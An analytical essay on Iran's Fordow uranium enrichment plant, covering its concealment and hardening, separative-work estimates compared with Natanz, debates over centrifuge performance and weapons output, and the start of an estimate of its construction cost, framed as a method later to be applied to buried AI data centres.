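# Fordow and the cost of burying capacity, in uranium enrichment and AI compute

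## What Fordow is and why Iran put it under a mountain

The Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built in tunnels inside a mountain near the city of Qom. It stands on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, about 95 kilometres southwest of Tehran, according to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes. Iran kept the plant secret until September 2009, when the United States, Britain and France exposed it. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, compared with about 50,000 at Natanz, Iran's main plant. Published evidence allows at least a rough estimate of how much capacity per dollar Iran gave up by building inside a mountain. The same method can be applied to AI data centres, which a government or company might also want to bury or hide.

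Little of Fordow is visible above ground except tunnel mouths in a hillside, one large support building, and a fence with a single checkpoint. The number of tunnel mouths is uncertain. Iran Watch lists three major entrances; the CNN report *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs* (Cotovio and Lendon, June 2025) counts five; and the BBC estimates six. The best view of the inside comes from design drawings in Iranian files that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) reproduces drawings that show a main hall 250 metres long and 13 metres wide, and traps in the tunnels to catch blast and debris from a bomb at the entrance.

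Fordow's depth is its most important feature, and it too is an estimate. Cotovio and Lendon put the main halls 80 to 90 metres down, the usual figure, while DW gives 60 to 90 metres for the tunnels. The largest American penetrating bomb can reportedly reach about 60 metres, the low end of DW's range. An engineer told Ynetnews that the site is built in hard sedimentary rock, such as limestone and dolomite, and lined with concrete.

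Satellite images show building at the mountain between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, though Iran dates the enrichment plant itself to the second half of 2007. Enrichment began in December 2011, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers banned enrichment there for fifteen years. Iran resumed it in November 2019, after the United States had left the deal, and later raised the level to 60% uranium-235. American bombers struck the plant in June 2025. The Straits Times' *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, from October 2026, describes Fordow as at least badly damaged and probably out of action. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports that by November Iran had still not let international inspectors back in.

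### Enrichment, separative work and safeguards

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb or an ordinary power reactor. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium has about 90% or more. Uranium below 20% is called low-enriched uranium, or LEU.

An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 by feeding uranium into centrifuges as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. A centrifuge is a cylinder that spins very fast inside a casing. The spin pushes the slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, towards the wall, so the gas nearer the middle comes out a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the gas further. A cascade of the IR-1, Iran's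 first model, has 164 to 174 machines.

Kilograms of product are a poor measure of what a plant can do, because a kilogram of reactor fuel takes far less effort than a kilogram of bomb material. Engineers use the separative work unit (SWU) instead. If a plant takes in F kilograms of feed and turns out P kilograms of product and T kilograms of depleted waste, the work it has done is

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

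and p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. V measures how well sorted a batch is: it is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the batch approaches either pure isotope. A plant's capacity is the number of SWU it can deliver in a year.

By this formula, making one kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 SWU, with waste at 0.3%. Making it from uranium already at 3% takes about 59 SWU, with waste at the natural level. More than two thirds of the enrichment work needed to reach 90% is done by the time the uranium reaches 3%, which is still too low for most reactors. A plant too small to fuel power stations can therefore still matter a good deal for weapons if it has a supply of LEU.

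The same model of centrifuge can serve either purpose, so outsiders need to know what goes into a plant and what comes out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, uses declarations and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material. In 2003 Iran agreed to a rule that requires a state to hand over preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, but it stopped applying the rule in March 2007. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) holds that Iran remained bound by the rule and that its late notice of Fordow was inconsistent with its obligations, even by Iran's own date for the decision to build.

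### Natanz, the plant to compare it with

Natanz is also underground, but its builders dug a pit, built the halls in it and covered them over. The depth of the halls is usually given as about 8 metres. Digging a pit allowed Iran to build wide. NTI's *Fuel Enrichment Plant (FEP)* describes three large underground buildings, two of them designed to hold a total of 50,000 centrifuges. A smaller pilot plant stood above ground on the same site.

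Natanz also began as a secret. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, revealed it in 2002, and IAEA inspectors first visited in 2003. The main plant has run at least partly since February 2007, and it was under inspection until the bombing of 2025. Natanz is an imperfect yardstick for Fordow because it isn't an ordinary surface factory. Iran had already spent some money on protection there, so comparing the two plants will tend to understate the cost of going from no cover to a mountain.

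### Surviving attack and staying unseen

"Burying" a plant can mean hardening it, concealing it, or both. Hardening is building the site to survive an attack, even if the attacker knows where it is. Concealment is keeping the site's existence or purpose unknown, whether or not it could survive an attack. An American official described Fordow in both ways in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), calling it "very heavily protected, very heavily disguised".

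The depth of rock, the blast traps and the concrete linings protect the plant from attack. Covers over the tunnel entrances may have helped hide it, and the camouflage that Iran later put over what experts took to be a ventilation shaft certainly did. Albright and colleagues report that secrecy rules also limited knowledge of the plant to the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Building on a Revolutionary Guard base helped with both protection and concealment, because a military site already has guards and digging there does not immediately suggest uranium enrichment.

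But the aims also conflict. Tunnelling takes years and leaves heaps of spoil, and satellites can photograph all of it. A builder who cared only about secrecy might do better with an ordinary building among similar ones, which would be hard to pick out, though easy to destroy. One possible example is Farayand Technique, a workshop in an industrial park near Isfahan. Albright and colleagues report that some inspectors who visited between 2003 and 2006 thought Iran might originally have meant it as a backup or pilot enrichment plant.

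Exposure ends a site's secrecy but leaves its physical protection intact. Natanz was no longer secret after 2002, but its roof was as thick as before. Fordow's rock cover likewise remained after the site was exposed in 2009, and Iran still thought the plant worth finishing. Secrecy can also be lost only in part. Western agencies had noticed the Fordow site, near Qom, years before they agreed on what it was for. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but as of 2026 the IAEA does not know its exact location, according to the Cyprus Mail.

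### Two accounts of the purpose

Iran said it chose Fordow so that enrichment could continue if Natanz were bombed. In a letter of 28 October 2009, which the IAEA quotes, Iran wrote that Natanz was among the targets threatened with military attack. Its atomic energy organisation had therefore asked the Passive Defence Organisation, which protects such sites, for a place to put a "contingency enrichment plant". The Passive Defence Organisation handed over Fordow, one of several centres it had already prepared, in the second half of 2007. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, showed little concern in public and described the site as a bunker to protect things.

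At the White House briefing, American officials claimed that Iran had intended Fordow to be secret when it began building the plant, which gave it an option to make weapon-grade uranium. They reasoned that Natanz was a poor place to make a bomb because inspectors would notice any attempt, and expelling them would itself reveal Iran's intent. A state that wanted the option would therefore build a second plant in secret. They added that three thousand centrifuges were too few to make commercial sense but about right for a bomb or two a year. They did not claim to know that the cascades were designed to make weapon-grade uranium.

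The plant's small size is weaker evidence of a weapons purpose than it first appears. The Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow*, written a few weeks after the exposure, agrees that the plant was far too small for commercial fuel, but finds it also too small to be of great use to a weapons programme, and suggests that it may have been one of several planned covert plants. How much weapon-grade uranium the plant could have made depends heavily on its feed material. The seized files include a draft agreement, which Israeli officials date to about 2001, that transfers responsibility for enriching uranium from 3% to over 90% to the Defence Ministry, away from the atomic energy organisation. Albright and colleagues estimate that starting from LEU would have roughly tripled the plant's output of weapon-grade uranium, from less than one weapon's worth a year to one or two, which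 fits the ratio of 193 to 59 SWU above.

Iran's only known domestic source of low-enriched uranium was Natanz, which was under inspection. To feed Fordow, Iran must have either had a foreign supply, for which there is no public proof, or planned to rush material from Natanz in a crisis. In the second case, inspectors would soon raise the alarm, and Fordow would need both secrecy and rock to protect it from bombing until it finished the last enrichment steps.

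Inspectors' observations in late October 2009 tentatively support the same conclusion. In one hall the piping suited LEU production. In the other, according to Albright and colleagues, workers were tearing out all the cascade piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed larger ovens for heating the feed. Several inspectors thought instead that the hall had been designed for the later steps towards weapon grade and was being hastily converted. Containers of highly enriched feed have to be small to prevent an accidental chain reaction, which would explain why the feed area was cramped and suddenly needed more space. Over the next two and a half years Iran gave the IAEA four different descriptions of the plant's purpose.

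This evidence is not conclusive. The IAEA report of November 2009 confirms that the plant matched the design information Iran had by then supplied. The inspectors' suspicions became public only later, through secondhand accounts. The seized files came through Israel, which had an interest in the matter, and they do not cover what happened to the plant after Iran reorganised its weapons programme in 2003. A cascade drawing reportedly from 2007 shows a layout for LEU. Albright and colleagues think it may have been a cover story prepared in advance, but acknowledge that some disagree.

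Still, Iran's chronology is doubtful. Construction in 2002 could fit it if the site began as a general-purpose military bunker and was given a new use in 2007, but the seized drawings of an enrichment plant, if genuine, contradict it. Iran's stated motive is more plausible, because the early weapons planners also wanted a deeply buried site that would be less vulnerable than Natanz. Iran probably feared bombing throughout. The American account also explains why Iran kept the site secret, which it would not have needed to do for a mere backup plant.

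### The capacity penalty

Whatever the plant was for, Iran gave something up to put it where it did. The capacity penalty is the fall in capacity per dollar at a buried or hidden site, compared with an ordinary site holding the same equipment (the same model of machine, though not necessarily as many of them):

penalty = 1 − (capacity per dollar at the buried site) / (capacity per dollar at the ordinary site)

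The most obvious penalty for burying a plant comes from the higher cost of its shell, meaning the excavation, structure and access tunnels without the machines. A centrifuge costs the same to make whether it goes in a shed or a cave, so the size of the penalty depends on the shell's share of the total cost. In a hypothetical plant, the machines cost 70 units of money and the shell costs 30. If burial triples the cost of the shell, the total rises from 100 to 160 for the same output, so each unit of money buys about 38% less output. If the machines cost 95 and the shell 5, the same tripling reduces output per unit of money by only 9%.

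Cramped or secret sites also cost more per machine, because they hold fewer machines but need a power supply, cooling, ventilation, access roads and guards almost regardless of the number. At Fordow, the IAEA found a separate building for transformers and water chillers. Iran avoided part of this cost by relying on Natanz, which was to assemble Fordow's centrifuges and decontaminate its equipment. That is risky for a secret plant because it links the plant to a site that inspectors visit.

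Delay is another drawback of burying capacity, because money spent on a tunnel earns nothing until the machines run, and capacity that arrives years late is worth less to whoever wanted it. A schedule in the seized files has the plant starting in September 2001 and finishing in March 2004. Enrichment began more than seven years after the planned finish. Not all of this delay was due to the mountain. Albright and colleagues call the original schedule far too ambitious and say the American invasion of Iraq and the intensive inspections of 2003 disrupted it. Iran also had to rework the plant after its existence was exposed.

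An estimate of the penalty has to start with the plant's capacity in SWU a year, because the construction cost, which comes next, means little without it. The date of the plant's discovery shows how long the secrecy worked, and the record of the bombing gives some idea of how much protection the rock provided. One can then ask the same questions about AI compute, with chips in place of centrifuges.

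## Measuring Fordow's capacity against Natanz

Fordow could hold about one seventeenth as many centrifuges as Natanz. In May 2025, a few weeks before the bombing, its running centrifuges could do nearly a quarter as much enrichment work as those at Natanz. The two fractions differ because Iran put more than half of its most powerful production centrifuges inside the mountain at Fordow, where they took up about as much room as weaker ones. Fordow's value for weapons is harder to measure, because the number of bombs a year also depends on the uranium fed into the centrifuges.

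### Counting machines

Iran declared 16 cascades at Fordow, with room for 2,976 centrifuges. Natanz was to have about 50,000, or 48,000 according to *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis* (Barzashka and Oelrich, 2009). That is 16 or 17 times as many.

Published totals for Fordow vary, mainly because cascade sizes differ. Dividing 2,976 places evenly among 16 cascades gives 186 each. Albright and colleagues report that the IR-1 cascades Iran eventually ran there had 174 machines each, which makes 2,784 in total. Iran had installed about 2,700 by 2014, so the plant was nearly full. An early floor plan in the seized files shows 18 cascades, and Albright and colleagues estimate from its dimensions that each had about 168 machines, for a total of 3,024. Using the lowest of these counts raises the ratio only to between 18 and 19.

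However, Iran never came close to filling Natanz. Daily Alert's *The IAEA Report on Iran* (2009), which reprints part of an inspection report, lists 3,936 centrifuges enriching there in November 2009 and another 4,756 installed, together about three times as many as Fordow was designed to hold. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* lists only about 9,000 in operation in October 2015. Fordow was tiny compared with the capacity of the Natanz halls, but much less so compared with the number of centrifuges Iran had installed in them. The capacity of the halls matters more for the cost of burial, because Iran had to pay for them whether or not it filled them.

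### How much work an IR-1 does

Iran has published almost nothing about the performance of its centrifuges, and the IAEA does not collect this data because it accepts that it is a legitimate trade secret. Early estimates for the IR-1 relied on the European and Pakistani designs it came from or on remarks by Iranian officials. Most ranged from 1.4 to 3 SWU a year.

Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich, both then at the Federation of American Scientists, worked instead from what Natanz had produced. They took four quantities from IAEA reports: the weight of gas fed in, the weight of enriched gas that came out, the enrichment of that product and the number of machines running. All the uranium-235 in the feed has to end up in either the product or the waste, so they could use the first three quantities to calculate the waste's uranium-235 concentration, which was 0.46%. They then used the SWU formula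 to calculate the total work, and divided it by the number of machines and the length of the period. They found that each machine averaged 0.44 SWU a year from November 2008 to October 2009.

Anyone can roughly repeat this calculation with Iran's estimates for the period, which Daily Alert reproduces: 10,395 kilograms of gas in and 924 kilograms of enriched gas out. If the product was 3.49% uranium-235, as in the IAEA's 2008 inventory, the waste was 0.44% uranium-235 and the work was about 2,100 SWU, counting only the uranium in the gas. Across some 4,400 machines, that is about 0.5 SWU a year each. Barzashka and Oelrich got a lower figure because they used independently calibrated measurements. The feed figures in Iran's logbooks were slightly too low and the product figures were too high by a larger margin, which made the machines look better than they were.

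At 0.44 SWU per machine, a full Fordow would deliver about 1,300 SWU a year. Oelrich and Barzashka calculate in Nuclear Engineering International that the plant would need close to a century to enrich one year's fuel for an average 1,000-megawatt reactor. This implies that such a reactor needs very roughly 120,000 SWU a year.

With 50,000 centrifuges performing as they did in 2009, a completed Natanz would have delivered 22,000 SWU, less than a fifth of what one reactor needs. Iran had planned on much better machines. Figures from Gholamreza Aghazadeh, then head of its atomic energy organisation, imply 2.3 SWU from each of 48,000 centrifuges, or about 110,000 SWU in all, nearly enough for a reactor. Fordow was certainly too small to make commercial sense, but at 2009 performance Natanz would have been too small as well.

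### The argument over 0.44

The estimate was a quarter or less of the usual figures, and it drew two quick rebuttals from the Institute for Science and International Security, which David Albright heads. In the first, *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, Albright and Brannan (2009) put the average output at Natanz at 0.6 to 0.7 SWU and called even that "undoubtedly too low". They thought 1.0 to 1.5 SWU reasonable for the new machines that Iran would install at Fordow.

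Albright and Brannan's second rebuttal, *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow* (2009), tested the estimate by using it to predict production at Natanz. They multiplied 0.44 SWU per machine per year by the 3,936 machines enriching in November 2009 and got 1,732 SWU a year. With waste at 0.4% uranium-235, that would make 704 kilograms of enriched gas a year, but Natanz had been producing at a rate of 996 kilograms a year.

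Most of the gap comes from the inputs. Barzashka and Oelrich had found that the waste contained 0.46% uranium-235, and a kilogram of product takes less work when more uranium-235 stays in the waste. More than 3,936 machines had also been running for much of the period. A calculation using 0.44 SWU, about 4,400 machines and the higher waste level gives about 860 kilograms. The 996 kilograms came from logbooks, and the remaining gap of about 15% is close to the difference between the logbook result of 0.5 SWU and the calibrated 0.44.

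A better objection was that some of the centrifuges might have been idle. The IAEA publishes the number that Iran says are enriching, but only for a few days of the year, and Albright and Brannan suspected that many of those counted were broken or unused. Between June and October 2009 the count fell from about 4,920 to 3,936, while by their figures output held steady at 2.75 kilograms of enriched gas a day. Either the roughly 1,000 centrifuges no longer counted had been producing very little, or the others had improved.

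Barzashka and Oelrich replied that using the lowest machine count in each reporting period raised their result only to 0.47. The objection would matter only if at least half the machines were idle. They also distrusted logbooks over periods as short as three months, with some reason. Their own first reply derived 1.0 SWU per machine from the August to October logbooks, and a corrected version gave 0.59. The rise in the calibrated data was small, from 0.43 SWU before August to 0.49 after.

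The two sides also disagreed about whether Natanz in 2009 was a fair guide to Fordow. Albright and Brannan expected Iran to learn from its mistakes and to have better-performing IR-1s by 2011. Barzashka and Oelrich assumed gradual improvement and accepted that their forecast for Fordow would be wrong if Iran did much better there.

The critics were partly right on this point. According to Eurasia Review's *Report Shows Iran Improved Uranium Enrichment In 2010*, a later study by Barzashka found the centrifuges performing 60% better than a year earlier, which would be about 0.7 SWU. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) uses an average of about 0.8, based on production at Natanz before 2016. The Washington Institute reports that American officials assumed 0.9 to 1.0 when assessing how fast Iran could make a bomb, while Tehran used 0.66.

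But the higher estimates had also been falling. Arms Control Wonk's *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (2010) lists 33 published figures for the machine. The first, from early 2003, were 6 SWU or more, and later ones fell in bursts as new information came out. By February 2010, Albright's own institute had moved to between 0.5 and 1.0 SWU for actual performance.

So 0.44 SWU was probably a good measurement of Natanz's machines in 2009 but a poor forecast for Fordow, which did not start enriching until the end of 2011. If each machine produced 0.8 SWU a year, a full Fordow would deliver about 2,400 SWU a year. It would still need about 50 years to enrich one year's fuel for one reactor.

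### Bombs per year

American officials had said at the White House briefing that Fordow could produce enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. In Nuclear Engineering International, Oelrich and Barzashka estimated that one bomb would take more than 3.4 years starting from natural uranium, or about a year starting from reactor-grade low-enriched uranium. Both estimates assumed the same 3,000 centrifuges. The two sides disagreed partly over how well the centrifuges worked, but the estimates depend just as much on the feed material and the amount of uranium in a bomb. Oelrich and Barzashka thought that Fordow made sense only as one of several sites.

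Oelrich and Barzashka used the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. In *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, Barzashka defends this choice by arguing that a bomb with less uranium needs a more sophisticated design, which would take longer to develop and would almost certainly need a test that could not go unnoticed. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) assumes 16 kilograms. Lincy and Milhollin trace that amount to an implosion bomb design that circulated on the nuclear black market and that Iran had access to. The smaller figure fits Iran better because its early weapons programme was working on implosion.

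The table applies Iran Watch's requirements, 3,200 SWU per bomb from natural uranium and 840 from LEU, to 2,976 machines.

| Output per IR-1 (SWU a year) | Basis | Fordow's total (SWU a year) | Bombs a year from natural uranium | Bombs a year from 3.5% LEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | Natanz in 2009, by Barzashka and Oelrich | 1,300 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | Natanz before 2016, by Lincy and Milhollin | 2,400 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
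| 1.5 | Top of the range by Albright and Brannan | 4,500 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 2.0 | A common estimate before 2009 | 6,000 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

With 28 kilograms per bomb, all the bomb figures fall by about two fifths.

The officials' figure of a bomb or two a year therefore fits either LEU fed into poor centrifuges or natural uranium fed into good ones, and they did not say which they meant. Albright and Brannan assumed natural uranium, because inspectors at Natanz would notice missing LEU. Barzashka and Oelrich pointed out a similar problem with natural uranium. Centrifuges need uranium as a gas, and the Isfahan plant that made the gas was also under safeguards, so Iran would have needed a secret conversion plant too.

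The seized files show that, at least in the plan of the early 2000s, the plant would be fed with LEU. Albright and colleagues assume 15 to 20 kilograms per weapon, so the planners' one or two weapons a year would require 15 to 40 kilograms, with the middle of the range near 30. From natural uranium, the plant would have made about a third as much, or a little under 10 kilograms a year.

These amounts also suggest how well the planners expected their centrifuges to perform. By the formula, producing 30 kilograms from 3% feed takes about 1,800 SWU, or 0.6 SWU for each of the 3,024 centrifuges in the early drawing. The full range of 15 to 40 kilograms gives 0.3 to 0.8 SWU per centrifuge. If the planners calculated similarly, they expected performance close to what Natanz later achieved and well below the 2 SWU that many outside experts would assume.

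On its own, Fordow would have been a slow source of weapon-grade uranium. Another table in the files, from about 1999 or 2000, lists a requirement for 200 to 250 kilograms of enriched uranium, which Albright and colleagues take to mean weapon-grade. At 30 kilograms a year, Fordow would have needed about seven or eight years to make that much, though when the table was drawn up Iran was also considering buying the material abroad. Making enough for the five weapons in the programme's plan would have taken about three years. This slow pace gives some support to the suspicion that Iran had other sites in mind.

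Iran announced ten more enrichment plants within days of Oelrich and Barzashka's first article, and they saw this as confirming their argument. They estimated that even ten Fordows would struggle to fuel one reactor but would suit a modest weapons programme very well. However, an announcement made under international pressure is weak evidence of what Iran had intended years earlier. The files show that planners wanted one or two weapons a year from this plant, an aim a single site could meet if it had LEU.

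Oelrich and Barzashka also argued that a state caught diverting LEU would do better to expel the inspectors and enrich at Natanz, where it had more machines. In late 2009, the centrifuges enriching at Natanz could do only about a third more work than a full Fordow. Even with every installed machine running, Natanz would have been about three times as fast. Albright and Brannan replied that an air attack would probably destroy Natanz, whereas Fordow was well placed to withstand one. If an attack was likely within months, enriching three times as fast would have done little to make up for Natanz's thinner cover.

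The same numbers make Iran's own account more plausible. Oelrich and Barzashka considered Fordow too small to be a useful backup for Natanz. It was far too small to replace the 50,000 machines planned for Natanz, but it could have replaced about three quarters of the machines enriching there in November 2009.

### The second hall

Capacity in SWU does not reveal what a plant is for. Better evidence is that workers were stripping a hall at Fordow when inspectors first arrived in late October 2009. All the pipework had gone by the second visit two weeks later, according to Albright, Pabian and Stricker in *Summary of Report*. Iran said it was correcting mistakes, which was odd given that it had already installed some 8,300 centrifuges at Natanz.

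Iran had not yet installed any centrifuges at Fordow, so the inspectors had to infer each hall's purpose from its fittings. In one hall, the points where gas would enter and leave the cascades, and the visible instruments, suited a smaller flow of gas than LEU production needs and stricter precautions against an accidental chain reaction. Some inspectors concluded that this hall was for enriching from 20% to 60% and then to 90%. The LEU piping in the other hall would also have worked for enriching from 3% to 20%, so together the halls could have taken LEU all the way to weapon-grade uranium.

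The early floor plan, which arranges the cascades in groups of six, six, four and two, supports the same conclusion. Each step towards weapon grade handles less material than the one before, so it needs fewer machines. A centrifuge expert who knew Pakistan's methods told Albright and colleagues that the layout was consistent with a plant in which twelve cascades enrich from 3% to 20%, four go on to 60% and the last two reach 90%, though it was not an exact match. The last two were separate from the rest, probably in a side tunnel. They appear to be the two cascades missing from the plant that Iran declared in 2009, which had 16.

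Albright and colleagues acknowledge some evidence against the weapons reading, such as the LEU drawing reportedly from 2007. The 18-cascade plan was also only an early sketch, and Iran could have dropped two cascades for ordinary reasons. The weapons reading still seems more likely because it explains both the fittings and the haste. However, it depends on what inspectors privately told others about pipes that no longer exist.

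Iran's declarations did little to clarify the plant's purpose. In October 2009 it declared a plant for uranium enriched up to 5%. It added research and development in September 2010, raised the enrichment level to 20% in June 2011, and declared in early 2012 that the plant would make both 5% and 20% uranium. Albright and colleagues believe that even after the rework, returning the plant to making weapon-grade uranium would have taken relatively little effort.

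### Stronger machines in the same space

A centrifuge hall in a mountain is hard to enlarge, but its owner can install better machines. Iran began installing IR-6s at Fordow in 2021. It says the IR-6 produces about 10 SWU a year. Lincy and Milhollin assume 6.6 in practice, which is still eight times the output of a good IR-1.

In June 2024 Iran told the IAEA that it would add eight cascades of 174 IR-6s, about 1,400 machines, to the two IR-6 and six IR-1 cascades already at Fordow. *Iran's Recent Increase in Enrichment Capacity at the Fordow Enrichment Plant* (Albright, 2024) describes this as "about 3.6 times more capacity", which is ambiguous. If it means that the plant would end up with 3.6 times its old capacity, each IR-6 would deliver about 4.5 SWU, assuming 0.8 SWU per IR-1, which is plausible. FDD's *Iran to Significantly Increase Nuclear Enrichment Plant's Breakout Capability* (2024)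 instead gives a 360% increase, which would leave the plant with 4.6 times its old capacity. That cannot be right, because each IR-6 would have to deliver more than 20 SWU, about twice what Iran claims.

Albright's estimates of what the plant could then produce far exceed the plans of the early 2000s. Iran could have fed its stocks of 60% and 20% uranium into the ten IR-6 cascades and made 145 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in one month and 225 kilograms in two, enough for nine weapons at 25 kilograms each. These estimates assume the IR-6s worked well. They are also high largely because uranium at 60% has already had more than 90% of the enrichment work needed for weapon-grade uranium.

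Comparing enrichment times from natural uranium shows the effect of the centrifuges alone. Lincy and Milhollin calculate that 3,000 IR-6s would need about two and a half months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, assuming 4,000 SWU per bomb. The IR-1s of 2009 would have taken about three years in the same space.

The last pre-bombing figures are from late May 2025. The machine counts below come from Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025), which bases them on IAEA reports but partly infers them from the usual number of machines in a cascade. The operating capacities come from Lincy and Milhollin, and the installed capacities also include the idle machines, using the same assumptions. Natanz here means the main plant, excluding the pilot plant.

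| | Natanz | Fordow | Natanz as a multiple of Fordow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascades installed | 101 | 16 | 6.3 |
| Cascades operating | 82 | 13 | 6.3 |
| Centrifuges installed | 17,426 | 2,786 | 6.3 |
| Centrifuges operating | 14,208 | 2,264 | 6.3 |
| Capacity of all installed machines (SWU a year) | about 51,200 | about 12,300 | 4.2 |
| Capacity of operating machines (SWU a year) | about 38,300 | about 8,900 | 4.3 |

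Fordow had 16 cascades, as in 2009. Six held IR-1s and ten held IR-6s, but three of the IR-6 cascades were not yet enriching. Natanz had only three IR-6 cascades. It relied mostly on IR-2m and IR-4 machines, which have a capacity of about 4 SWU each, along with more than 6,000 old IR-1s. This is why Natanz had about six times as many machines as Fordow but only about four times the capacity.

The figure for the IR-6 is the weakest part of this comparison. Lincy and Milhollin derived it from a period in 2022 when two IR-6 cascades at Fordow were making feed for the plant's IR-1s. They calculated how much feed the IR-1s would use, how much separative work it would take to make that feed from natural uranium, and how much of that work each IR-6 would have to do. The result assumes that the IR-6s made feed as fast as the IR-1s used it. If each IR-6 has a capacity of 4.5 SWU a year instead of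 6.6, Fordow's operating capacity drops to about 6,300 SWU a year, and Natanz has nearly six times as much.

The capacity penalty compares sites with the same equipment, so neither four nor six is the right ratio for it. The IR-6 worked no better inside the mountain, and Iran could have put more of them at Natanz. With the same centrifuge model in every position at both sites, the full Natanz design would have about 17 times Fordow's capacity. Better machines did increase the enrichment Iran could get from the same tunnel. In 2009 it could expect about 1,300 SWU a year from a full plant, and by May 2025 the operating machines alone could deliver nearly seven times that.

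## Estimating what Fordow cost to build

Fordow probably cost about $90 million to dig, line and fill with centrifuges, with about a third of that going on the tunnel. These are rough calculations, not Iranian figures, based on the plant's drawings, a 2009 estimate for Natanz and assumed tunnelling prices, so the total could be anywhere between about $60 million and $200 million. On the middle figures, a dollar bought about a third less capacity at Fordow than it would have at Natanz filled with the same machines. The tunnel may have cost ten times as much per centrifuge as the Natanz halls, but centrifuges were the main expense at both plants.

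### No published price

Iran does not appear to have published what it spent on Fordow. NTI's *Iran Nuclear Facilities* gives neither an operating budget for Iran's atomic energy organisation nor a comprehensive estimate of the nuclear programme's cost. A draft agreement of about 2001, found in the seized files, transferred a budget to the Defence Ministry along with the job of enriching to weapon grade, but Albright and colleagues report no amount. A figure may still exist in Iranian records.

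Plants with a declared civilian purpose can be easier to trace through public records. In *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program*, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian used government budget documents to track Pakistan's progress on a large enrichment plant officially meant for reactor fuel. Iran was keeping Fordow secret, and a line for it in a public budget would have revealed the plant.

Iranian officials have also shown little interest in accounting for the programme's cost. *Money is no object for Iran's nuclear program, atomic energy chief says* (Sinaiee, 2025) reports that a state television interviewer asked Mohammad Eslami, head of the atomic energy organisation, how Iran could justify the expense. He replied that "we shouldn't focus on weighing costs against benefits", and that an assessment should wait until Iran had the technology it needed.

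Even an official price for a secret tunnel like Fordow would deserve at least as much doubt as the official price of the Bushehr nuclear power station, which Russia built in the open. Eslami says that Bushehr cost $1.8 billion. *The immense cost of Iran's nuclear program* (Kasraie, 2026) quotes an energy strategist, Umud Shokri, who puts it at $8 to $11 billion, four to six times as much, and also cites an estimate of about $5 billion for completing the station.

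The large sums in circulation are estimates of Iran's wider economic losses, not of what Fordow cost to build. Kasraie cites estimates of $2 trillion to $3 trillion in direct economic losses from sanctions, and Iran Open Data puts the programme's cost in lost opportunities at up to $3 trillion. Sinaiee quotes a former Iranian official who said sanctions had cost $1.2 trillion over 12 years, and an economist who thought Iran's GDP, then about $400 billion, could have reached $1 trillion without them.

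The cost of sanctions doesn't belong in an estimate of what Fordow cost to build. The sanctions were a response to Iran's nuclear programme as a whole, and the UN imposed its first round in 2006, when Fordow was still secret. Iran would have faced most of them even if Natanz had been its only enrichment plant. Any share assigned to Fordow would also be arbitrary. One thousandth of $2 trillion is $2 billion, more than twenty times the estimated cost of building the plant, so the total would depend almost entirely on the share chosen.

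Fordow's exposure may well have made the sanctions harsher, but nobody seems to have separated that extra harm from the rest of the damage from sanctions. It would also be a cost of hiding the plant rather than burying it, because Iran could have declared a plant under the same mountain and avoided much of that harm.

Direct spending on enrichment is a closer measure of Fordow's cost, but it is still too broad. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2009 that Iran was spending billions of dollars to reproduce centrifuge technology that Europe had abandoned long before. That figure does not separate Fordow from other plants, or the plants from the research and factories that supported them.

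### Forden's estimate for Natanz

A more useful starting point is Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Natanz Cost?* (2009), in which Geoffrey Forden, a weapons researcher then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the cost of Natanz piece by piece. Working mostly from Western prices, he reached a total of $270 million. He called this a ballpark figure and repeatedly described his method as ugly.

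Of this, $75 million was for know-how, the shop-floor techniques for making centrifuges. Forden had no price for these, so he used the inflation-adjusted amount that Iraq had agreed to pay for the know-how to build an advanced solid-fuel missile. Iran had to learn to make centrifuges whether or not it built Fordow, so this cost doesn't affect the comparison.

Another $140 million was for 7,000 centrifuges at $20,000 each. Forden took the unit price from the machines that Urenco, a European enrichment company, was leasing to France. Urenco's centrifuges are much more sophisticated than Iran's IR-1, and he acknowledged that they might cost more for that reason. But he assumed that a machine's cost depends on how advanced it is relative to its maker's experience, so a crude centrifuge could cost Iran as much as a good one cost Urenco. The true price could easily be half or double his figure.

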